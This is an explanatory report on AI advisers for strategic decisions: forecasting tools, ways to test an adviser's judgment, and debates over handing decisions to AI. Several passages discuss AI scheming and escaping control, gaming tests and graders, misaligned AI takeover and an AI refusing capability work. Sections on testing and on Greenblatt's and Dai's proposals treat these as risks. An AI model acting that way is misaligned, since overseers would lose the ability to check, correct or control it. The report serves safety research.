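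Another tool would simulate the consequences of a plan. AI systems would play the main actors, and a "game master" system would decide how their moves turned out. The tool would run the scenario hundreds of times and report the turning points. Any bias in the game master would affect every run, so a result that appeared in most of them might reflect only that bias. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then.

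The remaining tool would use public sources to investigate current events. For any reported action, it would list several possible motives and the evidence for each. This is close to what the invented prime minister needed, although the facts that would have helped her most were secret. Forethought also warns that such a tool could present guesses as more certain than they are.

Some professionals already use AI for the early stages of this work. In a survey reported in the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), between 60 and 69 percent of foresight specialists used AI to gather and summarise information or scan for trends. They considered it incapable of true judgment at that level.

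Other proposed tools analyse arguments. *Hackathon categories*, the brief for a short programming event, asks for an "argument parser" that separates a text's evidence from its assumptions and inferences. A good one would have shown that, in the prime minister's nine pages, the data centre was a fact and the rival's determination to race was an inference. The brief also describes a "crux finder", which interviews two people who disagree, guesses the source of their disagreement, and takes a summary back to each of them until the summary stops changing. An "honest friend" would use one AI system to criticise a piece of writing as harshly as possible and another to explain the criticism kindly. The organisers' write-up, Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, argues that such tools have become far cheaper to build and that models can now check every sentence of a document.

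The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which supports new projects in this area, paid participants in its 2025 *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* $25,000 to $50,000 each to work on pilot projects for twelve weeks. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects are continuing, some with FLF's support, but further fellowships are uncertain.

In 2026 the Future of Life Foundation ran a competition for ways of using AI to investigate disputed questions and store the results for others to build on. Entrants had to address the origins of COVID-19, whether a particle accelerator could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. By 1 October it had awarded more than $200,000. The COVID-19 question shows how hard this is. Two well-prepared people debated it for fifteen hours in 2024, and six probability analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders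 of magnitude. A map of the argument could show where such analyses disagree, but somebody would still have to judge which one was right.

Several other funders support related work:

- Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists a tool that labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources, and another that challenges users' assumptions in an AI version of their own voice.
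- The British government's AI Security Institute funds Scientist AI, a project of the non-profit LawZero. As UK AISI describes it, the system tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of Johnson's co-authors.
- In November 2026 the Laude Institute gave a Cornell University team $10 million for tools that help communities hold public discussions and test the AI systems taking part, according to *Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate* (2026).

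None of these programmes has published a measured effect on decisions, partly because some of the work is so new. Cornell's award is only a month old, and Forethought's tools exist only as designs. Metaculus measures accuracy, the survey of foresight specialists measures use, and FLF's judges assessed how well an entry would help someone reason. FLF hopes to use the winning methods to guide its own spending, which it says could affect millions of dollars a year. If its staff recorded what they would have funded without those methods, they could produce some of the first evidence of an effect on decisions.

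### Is wisdom too vague to train for?

Leong's list leaves open whether anyone can measure wisdom in an AI system. Johnson and colleagues simplify the problem by dividing wisdom into narrower strategies. A rater can judge whether a model looked for another point of view or noticed a lack of evidence, even when nobody knows the right decision.

Raters can still reward the wrong thing, though. A model might learn to add a paragraph of doubts to every memo without changing its recommendations. In the nuclear tournament, Claude wrote that it might be underrating the risks of escalation, but it still escalated.

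Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls a more general version of this danger "epistemic misalignment". Developers train a tool on an imperfect substitute for the truth, and it misleads users without anyone noticing. For example, people might reward an explanation that feels satisfying but hasn't made anything clearer. Forethought has no clear solution. It worries most about conceptual research and least about forecasting, where events eventually settle most questions. The objection is therefore serious for an adviser meant to be wise about everything, but much weaker for Leong's last-minute check, which only has to catch gross errors.

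### Reckless users

Tools that help governments foresee crises can also help reckless ones plan wars. Gooen's *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics* lists among the risks that such tools could help malicious actors and speed up AI progress without matching progress in safety. Forethought adds that if better foresight requires more computing power, the rich could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. It recommends making the tools widely available and guesses that they would do more good than harm, but says this judgment is worth revisiting.

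Leong asks when a wise adviser might lead a reckless person to act responsibly. Suppose 100 leaders get an AI adviser that prevents one unit of harm for each of the 90 responsible leaders and adds 12 units for each of the 10 reckless ones. Overall, it adds 30 units of harm (120 − 90). If it persuades two of the reckless leaders to act responsibly, it still adds 4 units (96 − 92), but if it persuades three, it reduces harm by 9 units (93 − 84).

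Johnson and colleagues offer some hope, because people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. But that finding is about people's own choices. A reckless leader can ignore an adviser's concern for others, or switch to an adviser that expresses none.

### Will leaders use the tools?

Finnveden takes this objection seriously because forecasting methods never became common among human professionals, even though many of the methods work. He guesses that they weren't useful enough to let an outsider with good methods beat an experienced insider, and that professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, since AI developers already measure performance with numbers and AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts.

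Forethought points out that a tool has to benefit a particular person inside a ministry or company, who will risk their reputation to get it adopted. Price may therefore not be the main obstacle, which makes Todd's free version look optimistic. Finnveden weakly favored improving the tools outside government first.

Leaders such as Kristersson and Lee already use ordinary commercial chatbots without any of this help. Building good judgment into these systems is the harder task. One option on Finnveden's January list is to press companies to make the most popular AI systems more truthful and politically neutral. That would reach leaders who never use specialised tools, but the companies would have to agree.

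### Why not wait for better products?

Commercial AI is improving quickly and now does much of the programming needed to build a new tool. Forethought accepts that anyone with enough computing power may soon be able to build strong tools quickly. It concludes that the difficult parts will be paying for the computing, getting people to trust the right tools, and finding out whether a tool is right when the truth is hard to check.

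Having a good tool even a few months sooner could matter if decisions come faster during the transition. Suppose a government makes two major decisions about AI a year now and will make two a month at the height of the transition. A tool that arrives three months sooner would help with half a decision, on average, at the present pace, but with six at the faster pace.

Waiting is also risky because a mediocre product could win leaders' trust first and keep it, partly by recommending itself over its rivals. Forethought calls this trust lock-in and suggests supporting tools that outsiders can inspect. It adds that organisations too small to build the best tools could publish evaluations of them instead, which would be cheaper and give large companies a reason to improve their tools.

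The objection still applies to some of the work funders have supported, because a prototype from a weekend event is among the easiest things for a later model to reproduce. Data about human judgment is much harder to replace. Forethought recommends collecting examples of wise decisions and recording researchers' internal discussions now, since both depend on people working at human speed and extra AI labour may not speed them up much.

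## Can an AI adviser's judgment be tested before it is trusted?

A government can't test an AI adviser on the questions it most wants answered, such as whether a rival would keep a promise to pause AI development, because nobody knows the answers. It can test the adviser only on questions that people can check, and then try to find out whether good judgment on those questions carries over to the rest, but an ordinary test score doesn't show how likely this is.

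Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs contains a detailed plan for estimating how good an AI's judgment is. The tests have to stand in for work that people couldn't check. For example, a developer might hand over a project that lasts for months and uses hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI. Parts of that project, such as building a smarter AI or lobbying a government, would be too dangerous or costly to try even once as an exercise. Redwood Research expects the tests to be good enough to guide improvements, but not to provide a high level of assurance.

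### Substitutes for an answer key

The most thorough option is to test the AI in a different field, where experts can grade its work. The essay's example is string theory, which physicists have studied for decades. Researchers would see how much sensible progress the AI made on its own from a confused starting point. Ordinary models are trained on the physicists' papers, so the developer would first have to remove those papers from the training data or train a model on older text. The test would measure skill at research better than skill at strategy, because an AI can do good physics without deciding when to slow down or which government to trust. Redwood Research concedes that strategic decisions are harder to test with historical examples.

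An office could also give the AI a small part of the real job, as an employer gives a candidate a trial week. This tests the right kind of work, but only in pieces small enough for people to judge. Trial weeks are informative partly because employers have known many people, and someone who handles a small problem well can usually handle a slightly bigger one. People have much less experience of how an AI's abilities go together. For example, Claude Opus 5 led an index of conceptual reasoning but scored near chance at choosing between research proposals, a combination that few employers would expect in a person.

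Those two benchmarks are narrow exams, a cheaper method of testing. An exam can show that one version of a model is better than another without showing that either is good enough to rely on. Many exams also measure quality indirectly, such as by how closely an answer resembles a human expert's. This works until a model has a better idea than the expert, or until a developer trains the model so heavily to raise its score that it learns to imitate the expert's mistakes.

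A tester could ask a model to reproduce or improve on findings that researchers never published, which the model should not have seen in training. Redwood Research names two organisations with such work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study risks from advanced AI. Their unpublished papers may address questions similar to the hardest ones people would want an AI to answer. But an unpublished finding can be wrong, in which case a model with better judgment than the researchers would fail the test. The supply of such papers is also limited, and a developer that trains on them can't use them as a test again.

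The last method is to take an AI that has never practised forecasting, give it a large budget, and ask for the best forecasts it can produce. A good adviser would work out how to do the job, perhaps by training a copy of itself on old questions, checking whether what the copy learned still applied, and combining several approaches. The forecasts could then be scored against what happened. The test would also measure whether the AI puts its full ability into an unfamiliar task, which matters just as much for tasks where the answers can't be checked this way.

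Practice at forecasting would spoil this test, since a trained model might do well through habits that work only on forecasts. Developers still have good reasons to provide that practice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* is about such training, and Finnveden's newspaper forecasts would provide more of it. A developer can't use the same questions both to improve an adviser and to find out how it behaves without practice, so some types of question would have to be kept out of training. Even then, success on those questions might not carry over to others. Karkar and Chopra found that models' forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and wording of the question.

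### Models that know nothing after a chosen date

An AI adviser could be tested on past strategic decisions, but an ordinary model has read about their results. Telling it to ignore them doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* instructed nine models to use only what people knew before January 2023, and this removed just 48 percent of their advantage on questions whose outcomes they had seen in training. The instruction removed 91 percent on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, the subjects a government would care about most. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem. In the models trained to reason at length, 98.8 percent of the written reasoning contained no reference to information from after the cutoff, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others.

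The alternative is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that such a model is ignorant of later events because of its training, not because it is playing a role. Researchers could ask it questions that were answered only after that date. For instance, they could train a model on text up to September 2002, give it the evidence US agencies had about Iraq's aluminium tubes, and ask what the tubes were for. They could ask a model whose training text ends in 1957 how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have in 1960.

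Several teams have built models of this kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text up to 1913. A team of economic historians has made a family of models called Ranke-4B, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents much smaller models trained on Polish text up to 1918. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and took only about 2,000 hours of processor time to pretrain.

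The first results measure surprise. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and its surprise in bits per byte is

−log₂(probability of the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

If surprise rises by 0.1, a 100-byte description becomes about a thousand (2^10) times less probable. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after the 1930 cut-off, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in TypewriterLM and other historical models, whereas a modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat across the centuries.

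This is good evidence that the cut-offs mostly hold but poor evidence about judgment, because unfamiliar language can also make text harder for a model to predict. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern test of common sense in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent.

The historical models are also too weak to advise anyone. When asked about events from before their own cut-offs, talkie gave the right year and correct details 34.5 percent of the time, and TypewriterLM 6.2 percent. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that recent reasoning models scored above 90 percent on knowledge questions and on filling in missing text. The conversational version of talkie struggled even to fill in missing text. No published test of talkie or TypewriterLM grades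 advice on a decision.

Some knowledge of later events also gets into these models. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*, talkie calls a second world war unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. But Levine and colleagues found that it had also learned some details of that war and of the division of Germany, which their filter had missed. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM knew of the 1964 Civil Rights Act because libraries may date a journal by the year it began, which made later volumes look old enough to include.

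Measured leaks are rare. Even by a lenient standard, no model could explain more than 0.9 percent of the events after its cut-off. This is partly because these models recall so little about any period, and a more capable one might reveal more. Famous events are probably the most likely to leak, and testers would also be most tempted to use them. Later training can also bring in modern ideas. Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers while teaching it to follow instructions.

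A good result from a historical model would be evidence for the method used to train it, but even a perfect one would not be the model advising a minister. If the same method produced sound judgment in models whose training text ended in 1913, 1957 and 2002, that would be a reason to expect sound judgment from a model whose text ends in 2026. The evidence would be stronger if the historical models were about as capable as the adviser, but old text is scarce, which limits how capable they can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect enough text for a model roughly as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. In September 2026 *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest historical models.

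Recent training cut-offs allow much more text but leave fewer later decisions whose results are known. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, call their models' results a "conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy", since a stronger model might have foreseen more. If a small model avoided the mistake about Iraq, that would suggest the evidence was enough to avoid it, but a model that made the same mistake might just have been too small.

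### The generalisation curve

A developer can measure how quickly an AI's performance declines as its tasks outgrow the supervision it had in training. Redwood Research suggests deliberately weakening that supervision, for example by giving graders less time or only short tasks to grade. The developer would then test the AI on longer and harder tasks that people can still check with more effort. By repeating this at several levels of supervision, the developer could plot a curve and extend it to estimate performance on tasks that nobody can check.

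In an invented example, a developer trains an adviser with graders who spend one day on each answer. It then tests the adviser on three sets of 100 tasks, which take an expert one, four and sixteen days each to check properly. The adviser does well on 90, 86 and 82 percent of them, so each fourfold increase in difficulty costs four points. For the real adviser, the developer pays for eight days of grading per answer. A government wants to use it on questions that would take 512 days to check, which is 64 times the training level, or three fourfold steps. A straight line gives

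90 − 3 × 4 = 78 percent

If the government has decided that 75 percent is good enough, the adviser passes.

But suppose the true rates are 90, 87 and 81 percent because the loss doubles at each step, from three points to six. The next drop is then twelve points, so the real adviser does well on only 69 percent of the questions. With 100 tasks in each set, the margin of error is between six and eight points, so the developer couldn't distinguish this curve from the straight line. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 5,700 tasks in the hardest set alone. Checking them at sixteen days each would take one expert about 380 working years.

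More data wouldn't remove every problem. The calculation assumes that going from eight days to 512 is like going from one day to 64, but longer tasks may produce different kinds of mistakes. In a task that takes a day to check, the adviser might get a figure wrong. In a project that takes over a year to check, it might misunderstand the question in the first week and do everything afterwards correctly. For some questions the curve can't be drawn at all. Redwood Research notes that in philosophy and other conceptual work, people can't get a highly accurate answer just by putting in much more effort. And if the experts and graders share a false belief, the curve may be high and flat but wrong at every point.

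Redwood Research doesn't expect the results to form a neat graph, and it recommends looking for training methods whose results hardly change when supervision gets worse. This makes sense in the invented example, since a small error in the slope matters less if the adviser loses half a point at each step than if it loses four.

### Fitting the test

A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test may have improved only its score. Suppose a company tries 20 training methods and none of them helps, so every resulting model still answers 70 percent of questions correctly. On a test of 100 questions, the best of the 20 models will score about 79 on average, through luck alone. The apparent nine-point gain will disappear on a fresh set of questions.

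Fresh questions won't expose the problem if the same people grade them. If the graders like memos that compare every crisis to 1914, the company will select for such memos, and the winning model will do just as well on new questions. Redwood Research proposes using quick grading to choose a method, then grading the results again more slowly and carefully. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, the model has learned to produce what the first graders like. Developers could also train on some types of task and test on very different ones, and prefer methods they have reason to expect will work. None of this would catch a mistake that the better graders also make.

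An AI might also predict which tests people would probably devise and aim to do well on those. Redwood Research suggests studying the AI's internal reasoning, or deceiving it about the test to see whether its behaviour changes, if necessary by building an entire fake world. The essay allows that a developer might do the final training run partly on material it had kept for testing. That could produce a better adviser but leave less independent evidence of its judgment, and the essay calls it somewhat risky.

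### Checking that takes years

A short trial can cover a surprising amount of work because AI works fast. Suppose an AI will work for five months after a handoff at fifty times human speed. A trial lasting a fifth of that time would take one month and cover about four years of human work. The developer would then only have to assume that good performance lasts five times as long as it did in the trial. Redwood Research doesn't regard that assumption as the main difficulty.

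The main difficulty is checking four years of work. In fields where checking is about as hard as doing the work, reviewers might need years, or at least many months, and the lead over rivals could be gone by then. Scalable oversight could speed them up, but Redwood Research is unsure that it would help enough in all the fields that matter. Redwood expects the whole programme of tests to be "a huge mess" if developers have to complete it in a few months, partly because the tests rely on human taste and labour.

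All of these tests also rely on developers having ruled out scheming by other means. If a model is scheming, improving it against the tests might teach the developer nothing useful about honest models. Redwood Research still favours starting this work early, because the models might not be scheming and some lessons would probably carry over. It thinks that, as things are going, slightly more of the risk from deference comes from AIs that aren't wise, capable or well-meaning enough than from AIs that scheme. For a careful developer with months to spare, it thinks most of the remaining risk would come from scheming.

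### A minimum test for a government

A government can't run this whole programme, but it doesn't have to take a vendor's word for an adviser's judgment either. A body independent of the vendor could run a basic test now and keep the questions secret:

1. Have the model forecast events that happened after its training cut-off, with no access to the internet. This gives immediate results on long-range questions, which would otherwise take years. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) used only questions that closed at least 19 months after the stated cut-offs of its five models, a gap slightly longer than the eighteen months in the invented prime minister's question.
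2. Give the model the papers from past decisions that never became public, and ask what it would have recommended. A government's closed files are its own stock of unpublished research. The decisions should be obscure ones, since a model will know how a famous crisis ended.
3. Change a file in ways that shouldn't matter, such as its language or the minister's stated opinion, and then in ways that should, such as adding evidence that a rival's cabinet is divided. The recommendation should change only in the second case.
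4. Give the same tasks to the advisers the government already has.

The forecasting part can catch serious overconfidence with few questions. Suppose a model makes 30 independent statements with 90 percent confidence and must get at least 24 right to pass. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will pass about 97 times in 100, and one that is right 60 percent of the time will pass fewer than 2 times in 100. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public ranking, is an easy additional check. The newest models are harder to test on past events, though, because fewer events have happened since their training cut-offs.

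The closed files are closer to real advice, but answers based on them are harder to grade because nobody knows what would have happened if ministers had chosen a different option. The files show only what followed the choice they made. Retired officials could judge whether the model's advice covered the considerations that turned out to matter, although they may be inclined to defend what they did at the time.

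A failure would be more informative than a pass. An adviser that is overconfident about last year's elections, or that reverses its advice when the question is in French, gives the government good reason not to trust it on an arms race. One that passes has shown that it forecasts some events well, draws sensible conclusions from a file and isn't easily swayed by wording. It may still misjudge a situation with no precedent, lose track of a project that lasts months, or have hidden aims. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the government would need to repeat the test, with new questions, after every update.

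Redwood Research suggests that if strategy turned out to be the one skill nobody could test well enough, people could keep making strategic decisions for a time and leave other work to AI. They would be slower than rivals who let AI make those decisions too.

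## Should strategic decisions be handed to AI early, late or never?

No test can yet prove that an AI's strategic judgment is sound, but people may come to rely on it anyway. In February 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he expects people to hand over more of their decisions as they come to trust AI advisers. Much of this could happen without anyone deliberately choosing it. Researchers who would prefer a deliberate choice disagree about when to make it and which decisions people should keep.

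### The case for an early handoff

Ryan Greenblatt, who with Julian Stastny wrote Redwood Research's essay on deference, argues that a developer with little time should hand over to AI early. By "early" he means at a low level of AI ability, close to the minimum needed to do safety research, put the results into practice and set strategy without people.

People would keep some control. The AI would have to remain corrigible, meaning that it would obey a chosen group of people and let them change it or shut it down. People would also decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. The AI's job would be to get everyone through the dangerous period by building safe successors, dealing with reckless rivals and gaining time.

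Greenblatt wants to hand over strategic decisions to an AI with close to the minimum ability needed, because a weaker AI is less likely to be scheming, is easier to oversee, and would do less damage if stolen. He also thinks it would be fast enough, since an AI only as able as top human experts might work more than 30 times faster than they do. Suppose people need four months to prepare for the handoff, and the AI then has to do work that would take people 20 months. At 20 times human speed, the AI finishes in one month, for a total of five. At 500 times human speed, it finishes in about a day, which shortens the total by only about a fifth.

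He warns that a rushed handoff "poses huge risks" and would much prefer more time. He thinks a rushed handoff is probably the best option for a developer that can't get more time, but his essay assumes this without arguing for it. If almost no time is left, he thinks deferring even to an AI that is probably scheming could make sense as a last resort.

### The basin of good deference

The first AI to take charge wouldn't need perfect judgment if it could build better successors. Greenblatt says an AI is in a "Basin of Good Deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so, and to avoid a catastrophe in the meantime. An older version of the idea considers only corrigibility, or willingness to be corrected, since a corrigible AI would help people make the next one more corrigible. Greenblatt adds wisdom and competence because a corrigible AI can still choose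 a disastrous strategy.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but much less sure how hard it would be to reach. Given a good start, he tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks above 90 percent, even with a lead of only a month or so. Getting a good start is the hard part. If the chance of one were 50 percent, and a bad start always led to failure, the overall chance of success would be only about 45 percent. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the roadmap Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen, the most likely outcome would arguably be a takeover by misaligned AI even if a responsible company followed the roadmap.

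Staying in the basin also takes work, because an AI has to be kept safe to defer to as it becomes more capable. Greenblatt calls this work a tax and measures it as a percentage of the work needed to make the AI more capable. The tax could be negligible or far above 100 percent. At 200 percent, every month of work on capabilities requires two months of work on alignment and wisdom, so a rival that worked only on capabilities would advance three times as fast. The AIs in charge would then have to slow the rival down, for example by persuading governments to regulate it.

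### A workload too large to check

A 2026 essay that turns Greenblatt's argument into a diagram tries to explain why people couldn't simply check the AI's work. It describes a company that faces the risk that a rival might cause a catastrophe and the risk that its own AI might be scheming and escape control. The company chooses how long to keep training more capable AI, how to divide the remaining time between testing the AI and using it, and how closely people check what it does. Close checking guards against scheming but slows the work of dealing with the rival. More training makes the AI more useful but leaves less time for testing and may make scheming more likely.

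Suppose the rival is three months away from AI that rapidly improves itself, and that handling this safely would take people between 25 and 125 years of research and strategy. The work then exceeds the available time by a factor of

25 × 12 / 3 = 100

at the low end, and 125 × 12 / 3 = 500 at the high end. The essay's author thinks unsupervised AI could work this fast by thinking 50 times faster than people and running as a very large number of copies. If people had to check the results, even scalable oversight might allow a speed-up of only about ten times.

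The author admits that the factor of 100 to 500 is an assumption, and that supervised AI might be enough if the true factor is 10. The choice of factor matters a great deal, since the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion if it starts from 10. The author also concedes that a failed handoff after one month is worse than one after six, because in the extra five months the rival might stumble or governments might agree to stop.

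Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than either plan. They think companies will make AI more capable too quickly but hand over too late, because their staff want to stay involved. Eventually people would be too slow to follow events, and AI would take charge without anyone having prepared it. By then it would be more capable than it needed to be, and so more likely to be scheming undetected.

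### Waiting until 2040, or not building it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much later handoff. In this scenario, the United States and China hold back superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way. Meanwhile, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country can threaten to destroy the other's computing power, which deters cheating.

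This plan also ends with AI in charge of the hardest questions. In reply to a comment on *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that people should mostly be handing off to AI by the final stage. The delay gives many people years of experience with AI of roughly human ability, and the author hopes they would use those years to improve AI's philosophical competence. An early handoff leaves most of that work to the AI. The drawback of waiting is that rival governments have to keep an agreement for more than a decade.

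In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees no good version of a handoff to AI. He thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. In his view, most leaders of AI companies know that people don't want AI to take charge, but have no better plan.

### Handing over moral questions as well

Greenblatt would leave lasting questions of value to people. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand over most of these to AI too. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under this pen name while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought, and it gives his personal view. He wants AI that revises its values through moral reasoning, because fixing today's human values in place would preserve today's moral mistakes.

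He argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, since developers can train it to be good, whereas human evolution wasn't directed at goodness. It could also be far more intelligent and make decisions fast enough to keep up with very rapid change. Nearly every past society tolerated grave wrongs, such as torture and unnecessary wars, and he thinks it would be suspicious if the present one were an exception. He especially fears that people will neglect digital minds (AI systems that can suffer), which could one day vastly outnumber humans. An AI's moral advice might not prevent this, because he expects people to ignore it, just as those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it.

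He would hand over most decisions only after AI had met several conditions. People would need strong evidence that it wasn't scheming. It would need to be skilled at philosophy, willing to revise its values, and likely to change its preferences only for good reasons. It would also need a good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and intelligence far beyond that of humans. Greenblatt wants nearly the opposite on this last condition, since his first handoff deliberately avoids AI that is much smarter than people.

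The argument depends heavily on a guess about value. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10 percent of the value of the best possible world. He thinks the world people would create by default would have less than 10 percent of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1 percent of the best. Taken literally, these estimates imply that a 2 percent chance of the best world and a 98 percent chance of a world with no value would be better than the default. He doesn't recommend that gamble. A reader who doubts his percentages has much less reason to accept the risks of a handoff.

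He answers several objections himself:

- *It would take away people's say in their own future.* He replies that denying digital minds any rights could exclude far more beings. He also suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of space.
- *Whoever builds the AI could use it to seize power.* He suggests handing over power only when leading models from several companies agree on a plan. That is weaker protection than it seems, because models from different companies often share errors.
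- *It might be impossible to undo.* He wants a legal process through which people could take back control, at least if the handoff comes early. But he also expects a full handoff to put AI in control of the legal system, so the process would work only if the AI respected it.
- *People could keep the final say and consult AI.* He compares this to giving an amateur a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison assumes that people already know the AI is better. They know this about Carlsen because chess games end and somebody wins.

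It may also be hard to tell whether an AI is good at moral philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog considers it reasonably likely, but not guaranteed, that AI will succeed at philosophy, and accepts that people generally can't verify its answers. Fin Moorhouse, who hosted him on Forethought's podcast, doubted that having AI repeatedly evaluate itself would work well enough.

### Dai's hope that AI will recommend a pause

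Wei Dai expects that AI will by default be too weak at philosophy to guide people through the transition. Dai had hoped that researchers could fix this, but now thinks it may be too hard. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai proposes strategic competence as an easier target, because people have a clearer idea of what it is and developers can build on the simpler kinds of strategy that AI already learns.

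An AI with enough of this skill might recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous, because neither it nor anyone else is good enough at alignment or philosophy to do it safely. It could then help people negotiate a worldwide pause. Advice and argument leave the decision with people, whereas a company would treat an AI's refusal to work on more capable AI as a fault and train it away.

Dai acknowledges that the proposal could backfire, because better strategy would also help a misaligned AI take power. Dai therefore recommends this work only to people who are fairly confident that AI of roughly human ability will be aligned but worry about what comes after it.

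Another participant in the online discussion said that many people already understand why building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. This participant thought AI might gain that power, but mostly by taking over. Someone else worried that companies would succeed in training AI to underestimate the risks of making it more capable, which would leave it confidently wrong about the question the proposal depends on. A more hopeful reply was that an impartial system could recommend the same cooperative strategy to every side, which might make it easier for rivals to accept.

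### Keeping the decisions with people

One reply to Dai suggested building AI tools that make groups of people better at strategy, rather than making AI a better strategist. Such a tool might map the ways a rival could respond to a plan, or show two governments where their forecasts differ, and leave the decision to its users. It would need less strategic skill of its own, so it should be less dangerous if misaligned. Another participant thought AI's strategic skill would improve anyway as models became more capable, while the auditing and institutions needed for rivals to trust the same advice would take deliberate work.

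The main cost is speed. If people keep a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster than people would, the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If people keep 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest 50 times faster, the project runs about 14 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only 20 times faster. To reach the factor of 100 in the diagram essay, people could keep at most 1 percent of the work, and to reach 500, at most 0.2 percent. They could still keep a few irreversible choices for themselves, such as whether to start training a much more capable successor, but they couldn't review everything that led to those choices.

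That weakens the case for human control, because the earlier steps can settle the final one, as they seemed to for the specialists in Anthropic's trial. Keeping decisions with people is a safeguard only if they have the time and independent information to reach a different answer. A government without close rivals could have both, but a company with a three-month lead might not.

### How much time is there?

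In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts for when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

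Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. For that range, the same formula gives factors from 1.2 to 2.4.

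AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), released in August, reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even the group's most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration it inferred in its November update. The methods in that update give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but several rely on the same few measurements, so their rough agreement adds limited support. Still, a leader would be unwise to plan on having a decade.

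Short timelines make it harder for people to do the work themselves, which favours Greenblatt's plan to hand over early, but they also leave less time to prepare the AI he would hand over to. Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies should pause or greatly slow down, because they are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

People also disagree about how much extra time is worth. In an online exchange with Dai, MacAskill argued that each doubling of the time available adds about the same value at most, so going from six months to a year helps at least as much as going from ten years to twenty. Dai replied that several problems may all need solving. Suppose that the chance of solving one of them after a delay of x years is

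f(x) = 1 − 1 / 2^(1 + x/10)

The first decade raises the chance of solving one such problem from 50 to 75 percent, and the second raises it by less, to 87.5 percent. But if a good outcome requires solving four such problems, its chance is the fourth power of that figure. It rises from 6 to 32 percent in the first decade and to 59 percent in the second, so the second decade is worth slightly more than the first. A few extra months before a handoff would be valuable if MacAskill is right, but would leave most of the risk in place if Dai is.

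### Is expert-level judgment enough?

Greenblatt names four well-known figures in AI who disagree enormously about its risks, and argues that AI with judgment comparable to any of them would probably be good enough. His reasons are that evidence would settle many of their disagreements and that AI could pursue several approaches at once. He adds that a plan relying on human researchers would face the same disagreements.

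He concedes that poor choices on difficult questions could make the work take, say, five times as long. A developer that needed a one-month lead to do the work with good judgment would need five months with poor judgment, and many companies in his scenario wouldn't have that much of a lead.

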